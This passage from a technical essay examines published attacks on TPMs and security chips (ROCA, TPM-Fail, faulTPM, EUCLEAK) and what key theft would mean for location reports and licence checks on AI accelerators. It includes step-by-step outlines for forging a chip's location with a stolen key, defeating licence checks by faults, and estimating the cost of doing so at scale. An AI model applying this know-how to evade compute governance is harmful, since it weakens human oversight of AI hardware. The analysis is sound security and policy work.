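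The key identifies only one device, but the harm can extend well beyond that computer. A company network that admits the stolen laptop will also admit an attacker who has its key, and he can then look for data on other machines. He can also install the key on any number of computers, which will all appear to be the same laptop. A careful administrator might notice a laptop that connects from two cities at once. Duplicates are harder to detect under anonymous attestation, an option in the TPM standard that shows that a genuine TPM signed a statement but not which TPM it was.

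### Revoking a stolen key

A remote service can limit the damage by refusing a key it knows is stolen. The best-known large-scale example involved Infineon chips in Estonia's national identity cards, after Nemec and colleagues found a way to calculate the cards' private keys. According to anarc.at's *ROCA* (2017), a blog post, the authorities blocked the affected cards on 3 November 2017 and issued new certificates nationwide. State officials reported no evidence of identity theft.

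Estonia was in a good position to do this because it ran a public directory of the cards' keys, and anyone could recognise a weak key from its public half. But a key that someone has read with needles looks exactly like a safe one, so the issuer learns of the theft only if the owner reports it or somebody uses the key carelessly.

Tarnovsky's method requires taking the chip out of its package, so the owner is likely to notice that the computer is missing. The owner cannot tell whether the thief wants to sell the laptop or read its files, though, and a company that trusts its disk encryption may treat the theft as only a loss of hardware. Revoking each stolen laptop's certificates would stop the attacker from impersonating it, but would not protect files he had already decrypted.

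Revocation is also costly for an innocent owner. The manufacturer embeds the Endorsement Key permanently, so a TPM cannot get a new key when its old one is no longer trusted. Nemec and colleagues considered it almost impossible to replace the chip alone and expected organisations to replace whole laptops.

The theft of a key is most likely to go unnoticed when the attacker owns the device. If he opens a games accessory or pay-TV card that he bought, nobody else is missing a device to report. The same applies to attestation, which companies often use to stop a computer's own user from changing its software, for example to copy protected films. A user who steals the key from his own computer has good reason to keep quiet.

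### Attacks without the chip in hand

The flaw behind the Estonian replacement, which Nemec and colleagues called ROCA, lay in a software library that Infineon supplied with its chips. An RSA public key contains a large number N, the product of two secret primes, and anyone who finds the primes has the private key. Infineon's library built each prime p from a fixed formula, probably to save time:

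p = k × M + (65537^a mod M)

M is a known number (for a 2048-bit key, the product of the first 126 primes), so only k and a are secret. Because M is almost as large as the prime, the prime has little randomness. In a 512-bit key, for example, each 256-bit prime has only 99 bits of randomness.

The attacker guesses the second part of the formula and checks each guess with Coppersmith's algorithm, which can reconstruct a prime from about half of its bits. There are far too many possible values of a to try, so Nemec and colleagues replaced M with a smaller number that divides it. This made the number of guesses practical and left just enough known bits for the algorithm.

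Nemec and colleagues estimated that breaking a 2048-bit key, the only length in the version 1.2 TPM standard, would cost at most $40,305 in rented computing time and about half that on average. An attacker who broke many keys on his own machines might pay less than $1,000 each for electricity. They generated 137,000 keys on an affected card and broke the 24 that needed the least work, but they did not break a randomly chosen 2048-bit key. SecurityWeek later reported that researchers had demonstrated a faster version of the attack.

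On these figures, breaking one TPM key through ROCA cost eight to ten times as much as Tarnovsky's price for a repeat. But the attacker needed only the public key, and could work on it without taking the computer from its owner. Getting a TPM's public key takes some effort because there is no directory like Estonia's. Nemec and colleagues rated its availability as "limited".

The researchers who discovered the flaw estimated that it affected at least tens of millions of devices. Of the 41 laptop models they tested, 10 had TPMs that generated weak keys. In Estonia, 71,417 of the 130,152 keys sampled from citizens' identity cards were weak, as was every key in a smaller sample from foreign "e-residents". *Public disclosure*, by CRoCS, the research group behind the discovery, lists Microsoft, Google, HP, Lenovo and Fujitsu among the companies that had released updates and guidance.

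Nemec and colleagues found all this from odd statistical patterns in keys the chips had produced, without opening a chip or seeing the library's code, which Infineon provided only in compiled form, even for certification. Reading the code with needles would have revealed the formula directly, and the formula was probably the most valuable thing inside a chip of that generation.

An attacker can also exploit the time a TPM needs for a calculation. Moghimi, Sunar and colleagues (2019), in *TPM-FAIL*, measured how long TPMs took to create elliptic-curve signatures (ECDSA). A signature contains two numbers, r and s, and the chip calculates s as follows:

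s = k⁻¹ (H(m) + d·r) mod n

Here d is the private key, H(m) is a hash of the message, n is a public constant, and k is a random number that must stay secret. Anyone who learns k for a single signature can solve the equation for d. On Intel's firmware TPM and a TPM chip from STMicroelectronics (ST), signing finished sooner when k began with zeros. The attacker collects many signatures, keeps those that were produced fastest, and combines them in a system of equations whose unusually small solution reveals the key.

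Recovering the private key from the Intel TPM took 78 signatures in which the nonce k began with four zero bits. One signature in 16 meets that condition, so the attacker needed about 1,250 signatures, which took under four minutes to collect with administrator rights on the computer. *TPM-Fail* (Moghimi, Sunar and colleagues, 2020) gives 80 minutes for the ST chip, which had an EAL4+ certificate under a protection profile that explicitly covers timing attacks.

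They also stole the key of a virtual private network (VPN) server by timing about 45,000 login attempts over roughly five hours. They did this from another computer on the same fast local network, where timing is much easier to measure than over the internet. Intel traced its flaw to an outdated version of a cryptographic library and released a firmware update in November 2019. ST also corrected its chip, and HP and Lenovo issued updates.

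### Attacks on a device in hand

Other researchers with physical access to a computer bypassed the chip's defences. In *TPM Genie*, Boone (2018) put a small device between the TPM and the rest of the computer. Many TPMs sit on a plug-in card, and a practised attacker can insert such a device in seconds.

TPM Genie changes messages on their way to the chip. If an attacker has altered the computer's firmware, the start-up code sends the TPM a measurement that would reveal the change. TPM Genie replaces it with the measurement of the original firmware. The TPM then releases sealed secrets and signs a false attestation that the computer is running the expected software, but the attacker doesn't learn the key. The device only works while it is attached, and Boone's prototype supported I2C but not the LPC bus, which is more common in PCs.

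A laptop thief who wants BitLocker's key has little reason to open the chip if the owner has not set a PIN. In that case, the TPM sends the key over exposed wires at start-up, where the thief can record it with fairly cheap equipment.

Newer computers often have a firmware TPM, a program running on a protected part of the main processor, which has no such exposed wires. In 2023 researchers published faulTPM, an attack on the firmware TPMs in AMD's Ryzen processors. They briefly lowered the supply voltage while the processor's security unit was checking the key for its start-up code, which made the unit accept a false key. The unit then ran their program, which revealed a secret unique to that processor. With this secret they could decrypt the TPM's entire stored state, which is in a flash chip on the motherboard.

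The equipment cost less than $200, and the first attack on a computer took two to three hours. The secret never changes, so a later attack on the same computer requires only a copy of the flash chip and about 15 minutes of work. Someone could extract the secret before a laptop reaches its buyer and return for the data months later. The attack worked on AMD's Zen 2 and Zen 3 processors. AMD cannot remove the weakness with a software update because it is in the hardware and in permanent code.

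The researchers believed that nobody had extracted the full state of a widely used TPM before, so they evidently did not count Tarnovsky's work. They decrypted a BitLocker disk and published their tools, which is much better evidence than Tarnovsky gave for his claim that he could read every key on a chip.

Infineon's separate security chips also had a leak in shared code. Roche (2024), in *EUCLEAK*, found that Infineon's library for elliptic-curve signatures takes a varying amount of time to calculate k⁻¹ in the formula above. An attacker can measure this variation in the chip's electromagnetic radiation and work out the private key. NinjaLab, Roche's laboratory, states that the attack requires physical access, expensive equipment, custom software and technical skill. Moghimi and colleagues had noticed varying signing times on an Infineon TPM in 2019 but found no way to exploit them, and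 they later presented the pattern at a conference as an open challenge. It is unclear whether this was the same leak.

Roche demonstrated the attack on the YubiKey 5, a small hardware key for logging in to online accounts. GCVE's *FKIE_CVE-2024-45678* (2024), an entry in a vulnerability database, lists YubiKeys with firmware before 5.7.0 and YubiHSM 2 devices before 2.4.0 as affected. NinjaLab also lists all existing Infineon TPMs, because they contain the same library. Roche had not tested the attack on the other kinds of product he names, such as electronic passports and cars. heise online's *Yubikey cloning attack* reports a severity score of 4.9 out of 10, a medium risk.

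Unlike Tarnovsky's break, this attack has been independently repeated. Kondziela (2025), in *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks*, describes how engineers at the security company NCC Group reproduced it for a client.

### What the later attacks do to both sides' claims

| Attack | What the attacker needs | Cost or time per target | Products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tarnovsky, 2010 | The chip, in a laboratory | 6 to 7 hours after months of research | SLE 66PE family |
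| ROCA, 2017 | The public key | About $20,000 on average for 2048 bits | Devices using Infineon's RSA library |
| TPM Genie, 2018 | Access to the computer, and a device left inside | Seconds to minutes to install | Separate TPMs; tested on one type of bus |
| TPM-Fail, 2019 | Access to the computer or its local network | Minutes to 5 hours | Intel firmware TPMs, one ST chip |
| faulTPM, 2023 | The computer, opened | 2 to 3 hours, with equipment under $200 | AMD Zen 2 and Zen 3 processors |
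| EUCLEAK, 2024 | The device and expensive equipment | No price in NinjaLab's notice | Shown on YubiKey 5 |

ROCA and TPM-Fail, the two attacks that work from a distance, exploit mistakes in code that a manufacturer had copied into many products, so one discovery exposed all of them. The attacker needed only a computer. Tarnovsky could reuse a mesh map on every chip of the same design, but he still needed a laboratory and the physical chip each time. faulTPM and EUCLEAK are intermediate cases, because an attacker has to have each device in hand but can reuse a published procedure.

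Borchert's "one computer" describes Tarnovsky's attack on a TPM fairly well. The risk to Infineon's customers did not stay that limited for long, because ROCA, a flaw in the company's own software, exposed devices all over the world. Infineon's argument that such a difficult attack was unlikely to affect many users looks stronger now, since anyone who wanted a laptop's disk key had easier ways to get it than using an ion beam.

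Boone similarly calls Tarnovsky's attack extremely time-consuming, prohibitively expensive and "simply not portable". He goes too far, since Tarnovsky said that repeating the attack took him only hours. But an attacker who wants to read one particular disk is still better off attaching a device to the bus.

Borchert also said that a TPM was better than no encryption, which is still true. But using a TPM can be less secure than encrypting without one. Moghimi and colleagues concluded that the flaws they had found made some applications less secure than if they had not used the TPM. The faulTPM paper concluded that a disk protected by a broken TPM and a short PIN is less secure than one protected by a good passphrase.

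The later attacks support Tarnovsky's complaint that vendors oversold their chips better than his own attack did. A comment on Schneier on Security's *YubiKey Side-Channel Attack* (2024) quotes an estimate, apparently NinjaLab's, that the EUCLEAK flaw existed for more than 14 years and went unnoticed in about 80 Common Criteria evaluations. These evaluations were at the moderate grade for TPMs and the high grade for other chips. Independent tests of the kind Infineon cited in 2010 had therefore missed a mistake in code that its chips shared.

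Tarnovsky looked for weaknesses mainly in the hardware, and his team advised buyers to ask about meshes, metal layers and feature sizes. Those questions would not have uncovered ROCA, a flaw in Infineon's software library that made it generate weak keys. Stronger hardware such as the SLE 78 did not prevent the flaw either, because the keys were weak however well the chip protected them. In the sample that Nemec and colleagues tested, no Infineon TPM in a computer made before 2013 had the flaw, but every one in a computer introduced from 2013 onwards did. A company that replaced its old laptops to get a chip that was harder to open could have ended up with one whose keys an attacker could calculate remotely.

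## What a stolen key would do to controls on AI chips

A TPM mainly protects a computer's owner against a thief. Governments and researchers are now considering security functions in AI chips that would restrict the owner, by making a chip report its location or stop working unless it has permission. These functions, which researchers call hardware-enabled mechanisms, need a root of trust, as a PC does. The owner, whom the mechanism is supposed to control, is also the person best placed to open that root of trust.

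The damage from a break like Tarnovsky's would depend on whether the chip stores a secret key. A chip that signs reports about itself has to store one, and anyone who reads it can forge the reports. A chip that only checks a regulator's signature on a licence needs no secret, so an attacker has to change how the circuit behaves to get past the check.

### Why governments want such chips

Companies train the most capable AI models on specialised chips, often more than 100,000 at a time. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues argue that chips are easier to control than data or algorithms, because nobody can copy a chip over the internet and only a few companies can make one. They discuss chips that could prove how much computing a training run used, show how many chips were connected, report their location, or refuse to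 work without a licence. Governments that do not trust each other could use such evidence to check an agreement on AI development.

The United States' immediate concern is smuggling. It has restricted exports of advanced AI chips since October 2022, but some chips that companies exported legally have later reached China. A chip that reported its location could reveal this movement, and a chip that needed a regularly renewed licence would be of little use to a smuggler.

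### American policy in December 2026

The main proposal in Congress is the Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025. *US lawmakers criticize Nvidia decision to reinstate Huang as CEO* (Shepardson, Morgan and Rozen, 2026) reports that it would make chipmakers track the location of advanced AI processors and tell the government if they suspect that prohibited users have them. *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review, says the bill allows tracking through inspections of buildings, statements by the companies, or a signal that the chip sends when it comes online. The signal is the hardest of these to evade. The bill would not let anyone switch off a diverted chip (Infobae, *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus*, 2026).

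In early December the bill was still pending. The Senate had included it in its version of the annual defence bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026), but the Trump administration had not endorsed it. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that House leaders of both parties supported adding chip restrictions to the final defence bill. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI, guessed that at least a couple of the pending chip measures had up to a 65 percent chance of passing, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026).

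Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, has moved towards tracking without publicly endorsing the bill. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could meet the requirements. He has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

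On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require some overseas cloud companies to use its Fleet Intelligence software, so that US officials can check which chips they have and where. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the software covers more than 100,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), the type of chip Nvidia sells for AI. Nvidia had introduced the software a year earlier as an optional service. It will also inspect customers' sites after delivery, but has not disclosed any penalties for noncompliance, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

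Three days later Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told a Senate committee that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips into China, as the Los Angeles Times' *I need to be more careful* (2026) reports. As recently as October, Nvidia had described the known diversion as insignificant. Huang blamed a supply chain too complicated to track, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). If he is right, that is a reason to make the chips themselves report their location.

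Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU. The chip would have to verify the licence before it could connect. Congress may therefore have to consider both location reports and licence checks, which fail in different ways when someone opens the chip.

### Who holds the secret

Both mechanisms use digital signatures. The signer has a private key and uses it to calculate a signature for a message. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but cannot produce a new one:

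signature = Sign(private key, message)

Verify(public key, message, signature) = valid or invalid

The chip signs location reports and attestations, so it has to contain the private key. In a licence check, the regulator signs the licence and the chip only verifies it.

| | Location report or attestation | Licence check |
|---|---|---|
| Who signs | The chip | The regulator |
| Who checks the signature | A server outside the chip | The chip |
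| Key in the chip | Private key, which must stay secret | Public key, which anyone may know |
| What an attacker gains by reading the key | The power to sign false reports | Nothing that helps to forge a licence |
| What else the attacker must do to the chip | Nothing | Alter the stored key, the check, the meter or the mechanism that stops the chip |

The licence check has this advantage only if its designers use signatures with separate private and public keys. Some authentication methods use the same secret key to create and check messages, so an attacker who read that key from a chip could forge licences.

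### A forged location report

O'Gara and colleagues describe a method of locating a chip that uses several servers in known places. A server sends the chip an unpredictable message, called a challenge. The chip signs it and sends it back, and the server checks the signature and measures the delay. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay limits how far away the chip can be:

distance ≤ signal speed × delay ÷ 2

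Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. Suppose a company with permission to run a chip in Frankfurt secretly moves it to Beijing, about 7,800 kilometres away. A signal from a server in Frankfurt would then take at least 78 milliseconds to reach the chip and return over fibre, even if the cable were perfectly straight and the chip responded instantly. Deliberate delays only make the chip look further away, and the regulator can treat an unexplained delay as a warning sign. Satellite links or private cables can shorten the round trip, but not to the few milliseconds expected from a chip in the same city.

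An owner who can read the chip's private key does not need to beat the clock:

1. He opens the chip and reads the private key that matches the public key on the regulator's list.
2. He copies the private key to another device, which stays in Frankfurt.
3. He runs the original chip in Beijing and keeps it from answering any challenges.
4. When a server sends a challenge, the device in Frankfurt signs it and replies within a few milliseconds.
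5. The server finds a valid signature and a short delay, and records the chip as being in Frankfurt.

O'Gara and colleagues conclude that the method works only if the chip contains a private key that its owner cannot read. Adding servers does not help, because the device that answers really is in Frankfurt. The regulator also sees no duplicate, because the chip in Beijing never answers. A physical inspection could reveal the fraud, because the inspector would find the chip missing or replaced.

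Unlike Tarnovsky, the owner needs the chip to work normally after he opens it, because there is no point in forging the location of a chip he can no longer use. Tarnovsky kept his chip running while his needles were on it, but he needed only its data and did not need the chip to work afterwards. A thief who extracts the key from a TPM does not need the TPM afterwards either. If each AI chip has its own key, the owner has to open every chip he wants to move and keep each one working.

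Someone with a stolen key could also falsify reports about what a chip is running. In Fleet Intelligence, the GPU measures its own configuration, including its firmware, and signs the measurements with a key whose certificate chains to Nvidia's root of trust. Nvidia's server compares them with the expected values and returns a pass or a fail. An owner who had the key could alter one GPU's firmware. If they then copied the correct measurements from an unaltered GPU and signed them as if they came from the altered one, the server would return a pass.

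Nvidia offers this signed check only on its Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, not on the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100. Its description of the service doesn't cover how well the newer chips protect their keys against someone who opens them. According to The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*, an earlier version of Nvidia's location software relied on time delays and on the GPU's confidential-computing features, which protect data while the chip is processing it. The software probably has the same weakness as the method O'Gara and colleagues describe, but Nvidia has not published enough detail to be sure.

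### An offline licence check

In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, Petrie (2024) proposes a licence that a chip can check without an internet connection. The licence is a small file, signed by the regulator, that contains a number identifying the chip, a licence number, and the number of clock cycles the chip may run. In Petrie's example the allowance is 10^15 cycles, which would last just under eight days on a chip running at 1.5 billion cycles per second.

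The chip first checks that its firmware is genuine, using the manufacturer's signature, and then works through the following steps:

1. It looks for an unused licence in its permanent memory. The licence must have the right chip number, a higher licence number than any the chip has used, a plausible allowance and a valid signature from the regulator.
2. If it finds none, it asks for a licence and refuses to compute.
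3. If it finds one, it records the licence number, so the owner cannot use the file again, and adds the allowance to a meter.
4. It reduces the meter as it runs. At zero it stops and returns to the first step.

The firmware contains the regulator's public key, and the manufacturer's signature protects the firmware against changes. If Tarnovsky had opened such a chip and copied everything in it, he would have got the public key, the firmware, a list of used licences and a chip number that Petrie wants the owner to be able to read anyway. None of this would have let him sign a new licence.

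The firmware could still help an attacker indirectly if he found a programming mistake in it. Petrie warns that one faulty release would remain useful indefinitely to owners who had not updated their chips, because the manufacturer's signature on it stays valid. A public key is also safe to publish only if it was generated securely. The ROCA flaw let researchers calculate private keys from public ones, and the same mistake in a regulator's key would be far worse than in a laptop's.

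The attacker could try to change what the chip does instead of looking for a secret. He could replace the regulator's public key with his own, but the firmware would then no longer match the manufacturer's signature, so he would also have to defeat the start-up check. He could make the chip accept an invalid signature, stop the meter, or disconnect the mechanism that halts the chip. Petrie lists attacks on the meter and the halting mechanism among the risks, and says defences against them depend on the details of the chip.

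The tools used in 2010 could do some of the work of faking a licence check, since an ion beam can rewire a circuit and a needle can force a signal. But while an attacker who has read a key can remove the needles and use the key for years, one who overrides a check with a needle has to do it again whenever the allowance runs out, unless he makes a permanent change to the circuit that survives in a working GPU.

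A brief fault can still be enough if it makes the chip accept one long-lasting false licence. The faulTPM attack on AMD's processors used a fault to make the security unit accept a false key. An attacker could try the same on a licence check, so the public key protects against copying but not against faults.

Petrie's requirement that the allowance be plausible limits the gain from one such fault, but his method of recording used licences increases it. He suggests using spare fuses, tiny elements that the chip can change only once, and thinks a chip might have only tens or hundreds left. If each licence used one fuse, a chip with 100 spare fuses and a working life of five years would need licences of about 18 days each. With only 20 fuses, each licence would have to last three months, and an attacker's false licence would last just as long.

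### Where secrets return to the licence scheme

A licence scheme still relies on private keys. Petrie wants regulators to check that chips already in use have installed the new firmware and can no longer run an older version that ignores licences. Each chip would prove this with an attestation signed with its own private key. An owner who had read that key could keep the old firmware, sign a false attestation that the chip had been updated, and never need a licence.

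The same key would also help an owner stockpile licences. Petrie suggests that regulators ask for signed proof that a chip has used its old licences before they issue more. With the key, an owner could sign false proof that he had used licences he was saving, then use them later if the regulator stopped approving new ones. A stolen key therefore matters most for chips that companies already own, and least for new chips that leave the factory with the licence check installed.

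The most valuable private keys are stored outside the chips. Anyone who obtained the regulator's key could issue licences for every chip, while someone who stole one chip's location key could forge only that chip's reports. Petrie suggests spreading the risk by having several regulators sign each licence, or by requiring, for example, two thirds of them to approve it. The manufacturer's key for signing firmware is just as sensitive, because anyone who had it could release firmware that doesn't check for a licence.

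O'Gara and colleagues would put the regulator's public key in memory that nobody can modify. Petrie puts it in firmware, where an owner could more easily substitute a different key. But if someone stole the regulator's private key, a manufacturer could replace the matching public key by updating the firmware, which would not be possible under O'Gara and colleagues' arrangement.

Petrie estimated in 2024 that a firmware version could be ready within a year, followed by a stronger hardware version in two to four years. He found from Nvidia's public documents that the H100 appeared to have the necessary security features, but he could not tell how much protected memory was free. He acknowledged that a physical attack could defeat the firmware version.

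### The case against relying on one root of trust

The 2010 break supports a serious argument against making every control on an AI chip depend on one protected component. Infineon's TPM had a recent certificate, and Tarnovsky, who ran a small consultancy, put the cost of the job at about $200,000. O'Gara and colleagues estimate that each leading AI developer spends hundreds of millions of dollars or more, so $200,000 would be about a thousandth of its budget or less. A state laboratory could spend much more, employ specialists in each part of the work, and perhaps obtain confidential design documents.

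The owner of an AI chip also has advantages that a laptop thief lacks. He can buy the chip legally, practise on others of the same type and take as long as he likes, and nobody will report it missing. Most earlier work on chip security tried to protect the user, whereas O'Gara and colleagues describe a "new paradigm" in which the user is a potential attacker, though pay-TV companies have long had to treat their subscribers this way. Tarnovsky learned his trade in the pay-TV industry. The part of his work most like an attack on a controlled AI chip is therefore the copying of Xbox 360 licensing chips, which their owners could buy in a shop.

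A regulator might not learn that keys had been stolen. Infineon's own researchers had apparently kept quiet about a similar break. A government that had read the keys of its AI chips would also have good reason to keep quiet, and the regulator would go on receiving reports with valid signatures.

How much this matters depends on the opponent. Aarne, Fist and Withers, in the 2024 report *Secure, Governable Chips* for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), an American think tank, distinguish three situations, which O'Gara and colleagues adopt:

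- In a minimally adversarial setting, attackers "do not spend much on attacks" and are very anxious not to be caught. A company that could lose its supply of chips would probably not start a project like Tarnovsky's, and even a modest root of trust may be enough.
- In a covertly adversarial setting, attackers spend substantial sums but still want to avoid discovery. Reading a key suits them well, because the forged reports look genuine. Unannounced inspections are a serious threat to them.
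- In an openly adversarial setting, attackers spend very large sums and do not mind if others find out. They could alter a licence check as well as read a key, and an inspection would deter them only if it led to real consequences.

An international agreement between rival governments would fall into the second or third group. O'Gara and colleagues expect hardware-enabled mechanisms to be most valuable in such adversarial conditions.

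This argument has limits. The TPM's certificate covered only attackers of moderate potential, so the break is weak evidence that certification fails. It is better evidence that regulators should require certification against attackers of high potential, and tests with an ion beam, before relying on a chip that its owner may want to open. The SLE 66PE also had weaknesses that a designer can avoid, such as an unencrypted bus beside the processor core. AI chips have much finer wiring than the 140-nanometre chip that Tarnovsky opened, and their keys may be in a better-protected part of the chip.

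Applying the 2010 break to AI chips is an inference. Tarnovsky worked on a smart-card controller and made no claim about GPUs, and Petrie's eight references do not include Tarnovsky's work. The break shows that an expert with modest means could read a certified security chip designed to resist physical attack, but it does not show how hard it would be to read the key in a current Nvidia GPU.

O'Gara and colleagues recommend several layers of defence. They also suggest limiting the number of components that need protection and having chips delete data or disable themselves when they detect tampering. Infineon's mesh did not permanently erase data or disable the chip. If AI chips did so, a false alarm in a data centre could destroy an expensive GPU in the middle of a training run, a greater loss than a cheap smart card, so cloud companies would have good reason to resist a chip that reacted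 too easily.

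## Whether such an attack would scale to thousands of AI chips

An owner who removes the controls on a single chip gains very little, because training a leading AI model takes many thousands of chips. Borchert's argument that the attacker is "just attacking one computer" would therefore be more reassuring to a regulator, who can tolerate losing control of a few chips, than to someone whose laptop has been stolen.

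*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) says the protection depends on the attacker's goal. An attacker may need only one device to steal data, but might have to modify thousands or millions to get around a licensing rule. Whether the attacker can do that depends on how often a modification succeeds, what equipment is available, and how much time and money each chip takes. Tarnovsky's figures give a rough estimate of the time and money.

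### Ten thousand chips at the 2010 rates

At six or seven hours for each further chip and $350 an hour for the microscope, 10,000 chips would take:

10,000 chips × 6.5 hours = 65,000 hours

65,000 hours ÷ 8,760 hours in a year ≈ 7.4 machine-years

65,000 hours × $350 = $22.75 million

At $2,275 per chip, attacking 10,000 chips would cost $22.75 million. Tarnovsky's $200,000 for the first break would add less than 1 percent. Nvidia does not publish list prices for its accelerators, but at an assumed $30,000 each, the chips would cost $300 million, and the attack would add less than 8 percent. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes a defence designed mainly against a secret project by a non-state group with $1 billion to spend. Such a group could pay for this attack with just over 2 percent of its budget.

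Time looks like a bigger obstacle. Petrie and Aarne cite an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that a generation of accelerators stops being useful for frontier development 2.7 to 3.9 years after its successor's launch, so one machine, which would take 7.4 years, would finish too late. Ten machines running day and night would finish in about nine months. If the operators worked only forty hours a week, ten machines would take just over three years, and the owner would need about thirty machines to finish within a year.

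An attacker on this scale would buy ion beam workstations, because renting one around the clock at $350 an hour costs about $3.1 million a year. *Extraction of Secrets from 40nm CMOS Gate Dielectric Breakdown Antifuses* (Zonenberg, Moor and colleagues, 2025) puts the purchase price at several hundred thousand dollars, plus tens of thousands a year to run the machine. The attacker would therefore need skilled operators more than money.

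The calculation counts every hour as microscope time, which overstates the cost of equipment but leaves out wages. It also assumes that each chip has its own key. Its most doubtful assumptions are that the attacker never ruins a chip and that an AI chip is no harder to open than a smart-card controller from 2010.

An owner who ruins an accelerator, unlike one of Tarnovsky's cheap samples, has to pay for a replacement, so the attack costs him:

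extra cost per usable chip = (chip price + cost of one attempt) ÷ success rate − chip price

The table uses the assumed price of $30,000 and $2,275 for each attempt.

| Success rate | Accelerators needed for 10,000 usable ones | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10,000 | $22.75 million |
| 99% | 10,101 | $26 million |
| 90% | 11,111 | $59 million |
| 50% | 20,000 | $346 million |

Losing one chip in ten would more than double the cost of the attack, and losing one in two would make it cost more than the 10,000 chips themselves. Nobody has published a success rate for invasive work on an AI chip that must still work afterwards, so the cost could be anywhere in this range.

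### How many people would have to know

At forty hours a week, 65,000 hours of work would take about 31 operators a year, not counting the people who remove and refit the chips. Petrie and Aarne expect that a company breaking domestic rules would trust only a few employees, for fear of whistleblowers, and would tamper with a small number of devices that it could plausibly report as lost. A project with 10,000 chips would be much harder to hide.

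Scaling the attack to thousands of AI chips would not be impossible. Dozens of employees took part in Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests, and a covert state operation might involve hundreds of specialists. The number of chips therefore protects a regulator fairly well against a company that fears discovery, but much less against a government, and it does not stop a government that has openly abandoned an agreement.

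### What makes an AI chip harder to open

Manufacturers make AI accelerators on processes labelled below 7 nanometres, while Tarnovsky's chip was made on a 140-nanometre process. Petrie argues that the accelerators' features are too small for gallium ion beams, the most common kind, to resolve.

The smaller features of modern chips would make the attack harder, but the difficulty is easy to overstate. The number in a process name does not measure any part of the chip. The closest wires on a "5-nanometre" chip are roughly 30 nanometres apart, measured from centre to centre, and the upper layers are much coarser. More precise machines than Tarnovsky's also exist. *Defense-in-Depth* (2019) reports that one commercial model, the ZEISS ORION NanoFab, can cut away circuitry with a precision of 5 nanometres. Such a machine would be rarer and more expensive than Tarnovsky's, and the attacker would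 have to work more slowly.

Depth is a separate problem. The chip Tarnovsky attacked had three layers of wiring below its mesh, while an advanced processor typically has around fifteen. To reach a wire near the bottom from the front, an attacker has to drill a very deep hole that is narrow enough to avoid cutting other wires. A beam that can drill at a higher aspect ratio, the depth of a hole divided by its width, damages fewer wires.

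The chip also has to work after the attack, often for years. An Nvidia B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, so the owner has to remove its cooling system, edit the chip and refit the cooling without leaving a hot spot. Switching the chip on inside the vacuum chamber, as Tarnovsky's team did, would be difficult with an accelerator running near full power, because there is no air to carry the heat away.

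Small losses of reliability add up in a large cluster. Petrie and Aarne cite Meta's report of 466 interruptions in 54 days, almost nine a day, while training Llama 3 on 16,000 H100 chips. If editing caused 1 percent of 10,000 chips to fail each month, the owner would have another 100 failures a month, about three a day.

### What makes it easier

An attacker can also approach the chip from the back. Manufacturers usually mount large processors face down, so removing the cooler exposes the back of the silicon. From that side, the attacker reaches the transistors before the metal layers. The researchers in Berlin had already attacked a simpler Atmel chip this way.

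The same approach helps with mapping. *Hardware Security Evaluation of MAX 10 FPGA* (2019) describes preparing a programmable chip made on a roughly 55-nanometre process. The researchers ground the silicon down to 10 micrometres and dissolved the rest with chemicals to expose the layers inside. One area of interest contained about 60,000 logic gates, which they expected to be quite challenging to reverse-engineer. Dissolving the silicon ruins the chip, so this method is for studying samples. Chipmakers have also begun to move power wiring to the back of the silicon, which would obstruct an attacker.

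An attacker may have a weaker target than the accelerator itself. If a manufacturer keeps the signing key in a separate security chip on the circuit board, it has little reason to use the most expensive process for that chip. The attacker could then work on a part with larger features and fewer layers, without using the ion beam on the accelerator. A mistake would destroy a cheap component, although the regulator might notice that one accelerator had stopped responding. Petrie and Aarne think an attacker could separate security hardware from an accelerator more easily if it was added to the finished accelerator than if it was built in.

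### Reading a 40-nanometre memory in 2025

The best recent evidence about such smaller chips comes from IOActive, where Zonenberg and four colleagues read secret data from the RP2350, a cheap microcontroller that the British company Raspberry Pi sells. TSMC makes it on a 40-nanometre process with eight metal layers. Raspberry Pi had offered a reward to anyone who could extract a secret from the chip's permanent memory.

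That memory consists of antifuses, which start out as insulators. To store a 1, the chip applies a high voltage that ruptures a layer of insulation about a nanometre thick, so the element conducts. The rupture is too small to see with a scanning electron microscope. Synopsys, which designed the memory, advertised that its contents were "virtually impossible to detect" by physical attack. Imaging each bit with a more powerful type of microscope would work, but Zonenberg and colleagues estimated that reading a 256-bit key this way would cost over half a million dollars.

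They looked for the electrical effect of the rupture instead:

1. They dissolved the package in nitric acid and polished the chip down to its lowest metal layer.
2. They removed the remaining metal over one part of the memory with the ion beam, which exposed the contacts of the memory cells.
3. They scanned the area with a very weak beam of positively charged ions. The charge partly switched on the transistors in the cells.
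4. A cell with ruptured insulation let the charge drain away and looked bright. An intact cell held its charge and looked dark.
5. They turned the pattern of bright and dark spots into data with a map of the memory, which they had made from chips filled with known values.

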